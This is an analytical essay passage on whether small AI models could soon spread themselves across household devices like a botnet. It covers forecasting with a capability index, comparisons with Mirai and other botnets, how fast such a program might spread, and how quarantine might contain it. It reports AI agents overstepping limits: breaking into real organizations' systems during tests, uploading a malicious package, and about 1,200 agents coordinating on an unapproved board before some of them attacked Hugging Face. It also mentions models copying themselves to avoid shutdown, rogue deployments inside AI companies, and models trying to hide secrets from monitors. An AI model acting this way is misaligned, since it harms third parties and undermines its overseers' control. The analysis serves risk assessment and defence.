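A model that had just installed Llama on a machine it controlled could surely start a program there, so the check before each launch may have helped more than the launch itself. Claude Opus 4.5 often produced unresponsive installations for Palisade, and a worm that mistook one for a success would leave behind a copy that didn't work and move on. If GLM-5.2 could see from the check that an installation had failed, it had a chance to fix the problem. That would make the result less impressive as a test of the model,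 but it wouldn't make the worm much less dangerous, because a criminal could build the same check into a harness.

Kurtzer complains that the programs were told to spread. That complaint would matter more if the instructions had also explained how to do each step, because the model would then have had less to work out for itself.

Marco Figueroa's call for rigorous science is partly justified. Five trials on one kind of machine can show that something is possible, but they cannot give a reliable success rate. Palisade ran dozens of trials for most of its models. His charge that Anthropic oversold the work as a breakthrough is harder to support, because the post discloses the missing login and says that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

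Kurtzer was right that the experiment did not demonstrate the headline's claim about replicating without a data center. Even the eight imitation devices were in Google's data centers. A capable model ran without a data center only on the TV boxes, and nothing spread between them.

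## Whether small models will be capable enough by the end of 2026

The small models in Anthropic's copying test failed, so the warning depends on how soon better ones arrive. ifanr describes the forecast as a question of when models with no more than about 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's ability. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from the past improvement of small models, which ifanr gives as 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The trend reaches GLM-5.2's level at the end of 2026.

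### What the index measures

The research group Epoch AI built the ECI to compare models released years apart. It combines 41 benchmarks into one score, because a single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models within one to three years, when they all score close to 100 percent. Google DeepMind paid for the paper that describes the method, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

The method relies on many models having taken several of the same tests. In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solved 78 percent of a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition but only 19 percent of FrontierMath, a much harder collection. From many overlaps like this, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every AI model at the same time. In its basic form, the relationship is:

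expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If D were 150 and a were 0.2, a model with a C of 153 would score about 65 percent.

Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. That horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the relationship still holds, a gain of 13.7 points a year means that small models can handle tasks six or seven times as long each year.

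### Three points in 80 days

At 13.7 points a year, small models should gain 3.0 points in the 80 days between 12 October and 31 December (13.7 × 80/365). If the trend line reaches GLM-5.2's level on 31 December, it was about three points below that level when the post appeared on 12 October. By the five-point rule, that gap is the difference between managing a one-hour task and a 90-minute one.

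But the line is an average of past progress, and the best small model on a given day may be above or below it. ifanr reports the rate and the crossing date without the two scores that determine the gap. A rough version can be worked out from a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35 billion parameters) | February 2026 | 144.9 | 141.0 to 151.4 |
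| Qwen 3.6 Flash | April 2026 | 145.2 | 142.5 to 152.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9 to 161.2 |

GLM-5.2 is missing because Z.ai did not release it until 16 June. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which suggests an ECI of about 154. The stand-ins for small models are also imperfect, because Qwen 3.5 Flash is slightly over Anthropic's limit and the table gives no size for Qwen 3.6 Flash.

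On these figures, the gap in April was about 8.6 points. Small models improving at 13.7 points a year would close it in seven and a half months, around early or mid-December. So public data give about the same date as Zhou and Freeman's forecast.

That calculation assumes small models gained five or six points between April and October. If no small model had improved on Qwen 3.6 Flash by the day of the post, small models would have had to close the whole 8.6-point gap in 80 days, at almost three times the historical rate.

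The date is also very sensitive to errors in the scores. Every three points of error in the gap moves the date by 80 days, and the ranges in the table are about ten points wide. Those ranges probably overstate the uncertainty in the gap, since an error that shifts every score equally does not affect the difference between two models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and let people compare models directly.

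Still, a model's score can change when Epoch adds data and recalculates, even if the model stays the same. GPT-5 mini has 145.6 points in the May table and 142.0 on another Epoch page. This 3.6-point difference is larger than the gain the forecast expects from small models between October and the new year.

"End of 2026" is therefore best read as a central guess with several months of uncertainty on either side. ifanr reports no error range, but Zhou and Freeman make the forecast conditional on small models improving "at their historical rate".

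### How good a model has to be

Using GLM-5.2 as the mark could make the forecast too late or too early.

The end-of-2026 estimate could be too late because GLM-5.2 passed the copying test comfortably. The least capable model that could pass is somewhere between GLM-5.2 and the small models that failed, but none of the five models Anthropic reportedly used falls in that range. If 150 points were enough, small models on the same trend would have reached that score around the beginning of September. Palisade's four-country chain, which a 27-billion-parameter model completed in May, also suggests that a lower score can be enough, at least on powerful servers.

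The end-of-2026 date could be too early because real devices are harder to break into than the test machines and vary more. If a model must score five points higher than GLM-5.2 to handle them, small models will need another four and a half months, which moves the date to mid-May 2027.

Neither correction can be made with any confidence until someone tests models of intermediate ability, on devices with their ordinary protections left on.

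### What a general score leaves out

Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test, which measures broad ability and not any particular skill. The forecast needs it to predict one particular skill, the ability to carry a copying job through to the end. Palisade's results allow a small check, because Epoch's May table has scores for four of the models it tested:

| Model | ECI | Runs that produced a working copy |
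|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 33% |

Within the Claude family, models with higher general scores copied themselves successfully more often. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and succeeded less than half as often. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of its runs despite being a small model. Four models are a small sample, but they show that models with similar general scores can differ greatly at replication.

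Open-weight models may be particularly weak at long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Those two Claude models are more than five points apart on the ECI. A small model could likewise match GLM-5.2 on short tasks but fall behind on long ones, which small models already struggle with.

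GLM-5.2 may also be better at this kind of work than its general score implies. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware and software, Z.ai promotes it as the highest-ranked open-source model on three benchmarks of long coding jobs. A small model could reach the same ECI by being better at mathematics, and would then count as a match in the forecast even if it were worse at fixing a broken installation.

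The choice of benchmarks makes this a real possibility. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, probably with more internal benchmarks. His best guess is that it gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the top end. A version weighted toward agentic tasks would be a better guide to replication, and the separate scores that Epoch calculates for software engineering and cybersecurity probably would be too.

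Benchmark scores can also be inflated. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so this affects the forecast only if small models' scores are more inflated than GLM-5.2's. If they are, the lines on the graph will cross before small models are as capable as GLM-5.2.

### Whether the pace will hold

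Progress at the frontier has sped up. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 10 points a year. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of about 19 points a year since GPT-5. Comparing single record-holders is crude, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown. If small models follow the frontier with a delay, a rate of 13.7 points a year may be too low for the coming months.

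That delay offers another way to check the date. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, was roughly as capable as the best closed models of ten months earlier, though slightly behind OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Qwen 3.6 Flash was about a year behind. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so a small model with a delay of ten to twelve months would match it between October and December 2026. This check uses some of the same scores as the trend calculation, so it is not fully independent, but it does not assume a particular rate of improvement.

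Large open-weight models trail by less. In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated the average delay since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their organization's previous estimate of the delay, from October 2025, was three months. The delay seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comparable to the closed models of six or seven months earlier.

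GLM-5.3 also shows how much a model can improve without growing. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers can improve a 30-billion-parameter model in the same way, so the limit on size does not by itself stop models that small from improving, but nobody knows how much more they can gain this way.

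The main problem with applying a yearly rate to 80 days is that models are released one at a time, so scores rise unevenly. Qwen 3.6 Flash scored only 0.3 points more than Qwen 3.5 Flash, while the trend implied a gain of about two. One good release might make up for several with small gains. Whether small models reach GLM-5.2's level by 31 December could easily depend on whether one company releases a model in December or January.

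### A high score on slow hardware

A model at the right point on the trend line might still be too slow to be of much use on a TV box, because the ECI does not measure speed.

Many recent models get their best results by writing out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch's table includes versions of Claude that could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. At 0.39 tokens per second, the speed Anthropic measured on its TV boxes, that much reasoning would take almost 23 hours. On a TV box, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 only by reasoning at this length would have to skip most of that reasoning or take days to make a few decisions.

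A model's design also affects how long a job takes. The forecast counts both Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-27B as small, but Qwen3.6-27B needs about seven times as much computation for each token. A job that takes 36 hours with Gemma 4 26B could take ten days with a model built like Qwen3.6-27B.

Compressing a model to fit also reduces its accuracy somewhat, so it may need to score a little higher than GLM-5.2 before compression. Faster household devices would ease all of these problems. For the cheapest devices, though, a small model must match GLM-5.2 after compression and without long reasoning, and that will happen later than a small model first matching its score.

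### Two dates, not one

Zhou and Freeman's end-of-2026 date is for small models matching GLM-5.2. They say only that a working replicator may be possible "soon after".

Between the two, someone would have to combine the model with a harness, get it to divide itself among weak devices, and find enough devices it could break into. Some of this work could start before a suitable model exists, so the interval might be short, but the ECI trend does not show how long it would be.

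The Chinese technology site DoNews kept both dates but changed the meaning of the first. It reported that small models could replicate autonomously before the end of the year and that small replicators would follow closely, which makes the two predictions almost the same. ifanr instead suggested that a model that could both fit on household devices and copy itself might arrive within a year or two. That is vaguer than Anthropic's wording, but probably closer to what the evidence can support.

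### The position in early December 2026

The forecast period ends in a few weeks. The new ECI scores Epoch publicized in the autumn are for frontier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 the following month. The most striking result among open-weight models came from GLM-5.3, which Bogaart and colleagues reported had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it is also far too large for household devices.

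These results don't settle whether a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer has reached GLM-5.2's level. But if GLM-5.2 is at about 154, the best closed model is now 20 points ahead, so for the forecast to come true, small models need to match a model that is no longer very impressive.

The answer may come late, because Epoch concentrates on models that might be at the frontier and requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a score. Gemma 4 31B, for example, appeared in the May table without a score. If a company releases a good enough small model in the last week of December, the forecast will have been right even if Epoch does not publish its score until February.

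A fair test would compare the best open-weight model of at most 30 billion parameters released by 31 December with GLM-5.2 on the same version of the index. If the small model scores the same or higher, the forecast was right. If it scores three points lower, the forecast was about 80 days too early, which would hardly affect the warning. If it scores eight or nine points lower, small models will have made almost no progress since April, and the trend will no longer be reliable.

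The more useful test is to give that model the same eight-machine copying task. Zhou and Freeman assume that a small model will have the skill to do the task once it matches GLM-5.2's score, so a model that matched the score but failed the task would count heavily against their argument. If a small model passed with a lower score, the score would be a poor measure of the skill, and the danger would be closer than they thought.

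Anthropic did not predict a replicator in the wild by 31 December, so the absence of one on that date would not show that its forecast was wrong. But "soon after" has no deadline, so that part of the forecast cannot be shown to be wrong unless Anthropic sets one.

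## What a language model would add to an ordinary botnet

Criminals have run botnets on household devices for about ten years without putting AI on them. Even if small models become able to spread by themselves, it is not obvious what anyone would gain by replacing a script with one.

### The botnets that already exist

Mirai spread in 2016 by trying factory passwords on every device it could reach. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces its growth over seven months and reports a peak of 600,000 infections. One attack, apparently meant for Sony's PlayStation Network, also hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers look up website addresses. Many people in the United States and parts of Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, according to Begeek's *Des IA autonomes pourraient bientôt créer leurs propres botnets* (2026).

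The TV-box botnets of 2025 and 2026 were larger:

| Botnet | Devices | Kinds of device | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 at its peak | Cameras, video recorders, home routers | Knocking websites offline |
| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | More than 10 million, by Google's count | Off-brand TV boxes, tablets, projectors | Advertising fraud, renting out home connections |
| Kimwolf (2025–26) | More than 2 million | Mostly off-brand TV boxes | Renting out home connections, knocking websites offline |

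Renting out home connections has become a large business. A customer's traffic passes through a stranger's TV box, so it appears to come from an ordinary household, which helps the customer commit fraud and get around blocks.

The people behind BadBox 2.0 often did not need to break into devices. The FBI warned in June 2025 that some devices were already infected when people bought them, while others were infected by apps that their owners downloaded during set-up. Changing the password does not protect a device infected in either of these ways.

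Other household devices are easy to hijack because their makers put little effort into protecting them. Computerworld notes that they often run a stripped-down version of Linux and have no built-in way to receive software fixes remotely. Manufacturers make their money when they sell a device, so they gain little by fixing it years later. Owners have little reason to act either, because a hijacked TV box still plays films.

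Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

### What a script does better

Mirai's program was roughly 100 kilobytes. The compressed version of Gemma 4 26B that Zhou and Freeman ran on their TV boxes was 17 gigabytes, about 170,000 times as large. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send Mirai in 0.04 seconds but would need almost two hours to send the model.

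| | Scripted worm, such as Mirai | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 kilobytes | Usually several gigabytes |
| Doubling time | About 75 minutes at first | Days, by Zhou and Freeman's estimate |
| Visibility | Barely affects the device, though its constant scanning shows up on networks | Fills memory and keeps the processor busy for hours |
| Unfamiliar devices | Can't enter them until someone updates the script | Can try to work them out |
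| Controller | Usually needs one to give it orders | Could carry on without one |

Speed matters because worms compete for devices. Mirai shut rival programs out of the devices it took over, and Antonakakis and colleagues found that its later variants competed for the same vulnerable machines. A replicator that needed days to install itself would often reach an unprotected device after a scripted worm had already taken it over.

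A replicator would also be easier to notice. The owner of a TV box might miss a download of a gigabyte or two, since an hour of high-definition video uses about three. But TV boxes rarely upload much, so one that sent out many gigabytes would look odd to an internet provider. Films might also stutter, because the model would use memory the box needs for video.

The replicator's clearest advantage in the table is that it could run without a controller, but ordinary botnets have already partly removed the need for one. Computerworld says that many now have a distributed structure, which makes the people in charge harder to trace. Hajime, a worm that spread across household devices at about the same time as Mirai, had no central server, and its devices passed updates to one another. Hajime still needed a person to write those updates, but a replicator might not.

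The usual ways of making money from a botnet don't require a model on each device. The devices' computing power isn't worth much either. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a botnet of Kimwolf's size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, all 40 would cost $2,880 a day, or about a seventh of a cent per hijacked device. Kimwolf's operators could almost certainly earn more from the devices' internet connections.

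In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company that hosts a commercial model can cut an attacker off, and someone has to pay for the machines that run an open-weight model.

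A replicator would escape outside control by using its victims' computing power. But on cheap devices it would generate only a word every few seconds, a serious handicap for a program whose only advantage over an ordinary botnet is its ability to reason.

### When adaptation would be worth the trouble

Zhou and Freeman say a language model would mainly add the ability to figure out unfamiliar devices. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote the Mirai study, told reporters that this is less new than it sounds, because Mirai already ran on many kinds of hardware. Supporting a new kind took human work, though sometimes only recompiling the program, or translating the same code for a different processor. According to Begeek, Bailey thinks AI could automate that work, which would make attacks cheaper but not different in kind.

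A criminal could get most of this saving without putting a language model on any hijacked device. Household devices are mass-produced, so an attack that works on one camera usually works on every identical camera. Suppose a language model on the criminal's own computer needs ten hours to find a way into a camera, and 100,000 of those cameras are online. The criminal can then write a script that uses the same method on all of them. If a replicator had to work out the method separately on each camera, its copies would need a million hours in total. Copies that shared the method would waste less time, but they would still be much slower than the script at the same task.

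On this argument, a replicator would gain most where every machine is different and no single script would get far. That seems to describe a company's network better than a group of home TV boxes. The University of Toronto's worm, which worked out a separate attack for each machine, did well on an imitation of a company network.

Easy targets may run out. If manufacturers stop shipping devices with guessable passwords and fix the best-known flaws, a fixed script will stop spreading until someone rewrites it. A replicator could keep looking for other flaws to exploit. The Toronto worm offers some support for this, since it often exploited flaws that became public only after its model was trained. A criminal could also use a language model to update a script, but the updates would stop if the criminal was imprisoned or lost interest, unless someone else took over the script.

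Botnets have not run out of easy targets so far. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices about nine years after Mirai made the problem widely known. For cheap TV boxes, at least, the conditions in which adaptation would matter most still seem some way off.

Bailey also objects to the term "self-replicating". He thinks Anthropic's test program was closer to a dropper, malware that gains access to a machine and then installs other components there. That fits the eight-machine test, in which GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B and stayed on its own server. He also says such a program would have to retrain its own models to keep changing its form, as sophisticated worms do. This requirement seems too strict, because a program can change the software around a model without changing the model's weights. The Toronto worm occasionally rewrote its own code without any retraining.

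Bailey does expect self-replicating models to arrive, as does Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp. Canal told reporters he would have started to worry next summer, but that Anthropic probably has a better view of the latest research than he does.

### Malware that already uses language models

Criminals have mostly used language models to write ordinary malware, with mixed results. One developer spent about a year using AI to help write TuxBot v3, a botnet program for household devices. The AI introduced most of the bugs, according to Security Affairs' *TuxBot v3*, and nobody caught them because the code looked clean. The part meant to let TuxBot exploit many different security flaws did not work in the version researchers recovered.

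The security company Darktrace caught a simpler program, written entirely by AI, that did work. SecurityBuzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet* reports that it took over 91 machines and earned its makers about £5. The low earnings are a poor measure of the danger, because the program cost almost nothing to make.

In a more worrying case, a model helped run a botnet that was already in use. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* draws on more than 200 session logs left by a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. He described what he wanted in plain Russian, and the AI moved his botnet to a new control system in six minutes. The AI handled the design, code and debugging, and Trend Micro estimates that he did 11 percent of the work. He also used AI to crack passwords and plan a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada.

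In this mixed design, a large hosted model does the reasoning while the hijacked devices run ordinary malware. It avoids nearly all the problems of a replicator, because nobody has to send gigabytes to a TV box or wait hours for it to generate a page of text. Its weakness is the dependence on a provider that Lee describes, since Google can close the account. But that helps only if Google notices the misuse, and this criminal got through at least 200 sessions.

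Some malware calls a language model on its own while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a spying program it linked to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent requests to a Qwen model hosted online and ran the commands it got back. That November, Google described PromptFlux, which prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection by antivirus software. Google considered PromptFlux experimental and cut off its access to Gemini. Both programs relied on a model running on somebody else's server, so neither was a replicator.

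In a third possible arrangement, the worm captures a few powerful machines and uses them to run the model for the weak devices. The Toronto worm worked this way, according to a diagram on CleverHans, the laboratory's website. No AI company could stop such a worm by closing an account, and its decisions would take seconds instead of hours. But it would depend on a fairly small number of expensive machines, whose owners are much more likely to notice an intruder than TV box owners are. Even so, this looks like a more practical way to add AI to a household botnet than splitting a model across 15 boxes.

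AI can also help people build a dangerous worm that contains no model. Sabin mentions one such worm, which researchers at the security company Calif built with AI's help. It could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

### Who would want to release one

A criminal who wants money has little reason to prefer a self-copying model to an ordinary botnet. It would be slower than a script and harder to control, and a botnet that its owner can't control is hard to rent out. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says some malicious users have switched to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. But those users can run the models on their own computers and don't need them to spread.

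Early computer worms earned nothing for the people who wrote them, and somebody might likewise release a replicator out of curiosity or spite. Extortion is another possible motive, since the threat to release a replicator that nobody can call back might be worth more than the replicator itself. It would take only one person with such a motive to release one, so such people seem a better reason for concern than ordinary organized crime.

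Governments already use AI for hacking. iDrop News' *Nightmare Fuel* describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations in 2025, succeeding in a few cases. Spies usually choose their targets and try to stay hidden, and a worm that spreads to strangers' smart devices is bad at both. But states have released worms before. In 2017, Russian military intelligence used the NotPetya worm against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. A state at war might accept that risk again, though it would probably want something faster than a replicator.

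The most likely source of an AI worm may be a careless experimenter. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released one of the first internet worms, which spread far more aggressively than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. Researchers who study AI worms today take precautions that he did not, but the events of 2026 show that precautions can fail.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

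During one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The package was there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the package gave Claude access to more of that company's infrastructure. Mythos 5 apparently believed that all of this was part of the exercise. If the exercise had been to build a self-copying worm, Mythos 5 could have released one through the same misunderstanding.

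Two of the affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself took until August to find a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and it turned up after staff began gathering records to share with METR. The company then extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A replicator that escaped in January and went undetected for as long would have had about seven months to spread.

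The incidents also show that some real systems are about as easy to enter as Anthropic's test machines, which critics had called unrealistically easy. Claude got into real organizations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but it had to search for openings. In one test, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. The incidents don't show how often Claude could get into a locked TV box.

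### Whether a model would do it by itself

Gregory Kurtzer objects that the researchers told the programs to spread. His objection is strongest here, because following such an instruction is no evidence that a model would choose to spread.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan researchers had reported cases in which a model copied itself unasked to avoid a shutdown. Those cases are weak evidence about what a model would do in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the scenarios.

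The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives more reason for concern. OpenAI's agents were taking a pre-release hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous behavior) switched off. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes researchers as especially alarmed by the summer's runaway agents, some of which had coordinated online.

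Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Axios, one of them broke into a third party's system during the attack because that system held information about CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. Axios concluded that the agents in both companies' incidents had stayed focused on their assigned tests and had not pursued goals of their own.

A model could copy itself without any drive to survive. It might do so because a task needs more computing power, or because it predicts that someone will stop it before it finishes. The agents at Hugging Face broke into another company's computers to do better on a test, and copying could likewise be a means to an end.

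Some evidence points the other way. The unreleased Anthropic model that had scanned 9,000 targets stopped its attack after finding that the cloud account it was in had "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge". Axios describes no case in which a model copied its own weights to another machine. Several of the break-ins happened because a model had false information about where it was, which is a different problem from a model continuing after it has identified its actions as forbidden.

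A frontier model would gain little from household devices because it couldn't run on them. It could release a replicator built on a small open-weight model, much as Claude installed Qwen on the machines it broke into for Palisade, but the frontier model itself would be no harder to shut down afterward.

A frontier model would have a better chance of surviving if it hid somewhere with data-center chips, perhaps inside the company that made it. METR studied that possibility in 2026 and concluded that models had become able to run small rogue deployments, meaning copies working inside an AI company without its permission, though not necessarily well. Wiblin reports that David Rein, who investigated from inside Anthropic, found several weaknesses that a model could exploit, but also found the models "comically bad" at parts of the job, including hiding secrets from the AI systems monitoring them.

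In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the much bolder prediction that a swarm of AI agents might control the whole internet within six to 12 months, through a botnet that would be hard to get rid of. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

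Amodei's swarm and Zhou and Freeman's slime mold are easy to confuse, but they have different requirements. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were frontier models running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could turn them off. A replicator on TV boxes would be far weaker and slower, but nobody could turn it off from one place. The summer's incidents are evidence that capable agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, but not that a small model on a TV box would. For now, a person seems much more likely than a model to start a replicator, either on purpose or by leaving a test connected to the internet.

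## How fast such a program would spread and whether it could be stopped

A replicator that someone released, or that escaped from a test, would probably start on a handful of devices. The harm it did would then depend on whether it copied itself faster than people removed the copies.

### Doubling every few days

Zhou and Freeman expect "a doubling time of days". The program would need about 21 doublings to spread from one device to 2 million, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet at its peak. That would take 42 days if the number of devices doubled every two days, and 105 days if it doubled every five.

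Scripted worms spread much faster. eWeek reports that Satori, a version of Mirai that attacked home routers in December 2017, infected 700,000 devices in less than four days. If it started from a single device, the number of infected devices doubled about every five hours on average.

| Worm | Doubling time | One device to 2 million, if the pace held |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, slower case | 5 days | 105 days |
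| Replicator, faster case | 2 days | 42 days |
| Satori | About 5 hours | About 4 days |
| Mirai, at first | 75 minutes | 26 hours |

Slow inference causes most of the replicator's delay. Setting up a model on a TV box would take a day or two, while sending even 17 gigabytes of weights over an ordinary home connection takes about two hours. The doubling time therefore depends heavily on the hardware. On devices ten times as fast, set-up might take three to five hours, and the replicator could double more than once a day. Palisade's four-country chain, which ran on servers with data-center GPUs, needed less than an hour per copy. The estimate of days applies to cheap household devices in 2026 and will shrink as people replace them with faster ones.

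Whoever released a replicator could give it a head start of about ten doublings, or 20 to 50 days, by first installing it on 1,000 hijacked devices instead of one.

### Why real growth would be slower

Worms rarely keep up their initial pace. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, which fits a doubling time of 75 minutes. At that rate it would have reached 600,000 in about a day, but it took almost four months.

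A replicator would also lose time on devices it could not get into. Anthropic's copying test left out this delay because it required no login. If a replicator could enter only one real device in ten and spent six hours failing on each of the others, it would lose 54 hours for every success. Its doubling time would rise from two days to more than four, and it would take about 89 days instead of 42 to reach 2 million devices.

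The program would eventually run out of new devices to infect, but the shortage would do little to slow it until late in its spread. If 4 million devices were open to it, it would grow at nearly full speed until it held several hundred thousand. Once it held 2 million, half the devices it found would already be infected, so it would grow at half its original rate. Under the standard model of growth with limited targets, the shortage would add only about one doubling time to the 21 needed to reach 2 million.

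The estimate also changes if each copy of the model needs a group of 15 boxes. The number of captured boxes then starts at 15 and reaches about 2 million after 17 doublings, but each doubling is harder because every group has to capture and connect 15 more boxes.

Slow growth helps defenders only if they notice the replicator. After ten doublings, which would take 20 to 50 days, it would be on about 1,000 devices across many countries and internet providers. Half of those devices would have been infected during the last doubling.

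### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For a worm, it is the average number of machines each infected machine infects. If the number is two, 10 infected machines lead to 20, then 40, then 80. If it is 0.8, they lead to eight, then about six, then about five, until the outbreak dies out.

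ifanr reports that the defensive part of Anthropic's post sets the goal of getting this number below one, which does not require finding every copy. With a reproduction number of 0.8, a replicator on 1,000 devices would infect about 4,000 more before it disappeared.

The reproduction number depends on how often an infected machine infects another and how long it stays infected:

reproduction number = new infections per day × days infected

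If each copy of a replicator made a new copy every four days on average, and nobody removed any, the number of copies would double about every 2.8 days. To bring the reproduction number below one, people would have to remove the average copy in less than four days. They would have less than two hours if the number doubled every 75 minutes, as it did at first with the Mirai worm. A slow replicator is therefore much easier to contain by cleaning up devices than Mirai was on its first day, when containing it that way was hardly possible.

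### What quarantine did to Mirai

Internet providers are best placed to do this cleanup because they can identify the customer behind an infected connection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87 percent of the internet addresses infected with Mirai belonged to broadband providers' networks. They also ran the experiment behind the cleanup figures that ifanr takes from Anthropic's post.

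They worked with a European provider that had several million customers. For about five months from November 2017, they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups:

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined them and explained why | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Sent an email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told them nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

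The quarantine, known as a walled garden, blocked everything except 41 approved websites, including online banking, webmail and sites with cleanup tools. A customer who tried to visit any other page saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling out a form to explain what they had done.

The emails had no detectable effect, so the improvement came from the quarantine. The groups were small, and the difference between 92 and 74 percent is only about seven households in 40. But Çetin and colleagues had found a similar rate, 88 percent, among 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017.

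The 74 percent figure is for customers who had not been told that anything was wrong. Their infections could still disappear because Mirai runs only in a device's memory, and switching the device off and on again removes it. About 37 percent of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour.

A replicator could be harder to get rid of. If it saved its weights to permanent storage and set itself to start when the device did, a restart would only interrupt it. Far fewer than 74 percent of infections might then clear up on their own, and quarantined customers who only unplugged the device would still have the replicator when they reconnected it. If it ran only in memory, as Mirai did, it would lose a day or two of installation work each time someone switched off the TV box.

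Cleaned devices also stayed clean more often than the researchers expected. Only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group had another infection in the following five months, although vulnerable devices in the laboratory picked up Mirai again within minutes. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computers, which would not clean an infected camera. Until someone knows why those devices stayed clean, it is risky to assume that devices cleaned of a replicator would stay clean too.

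### Quarantine and patching together

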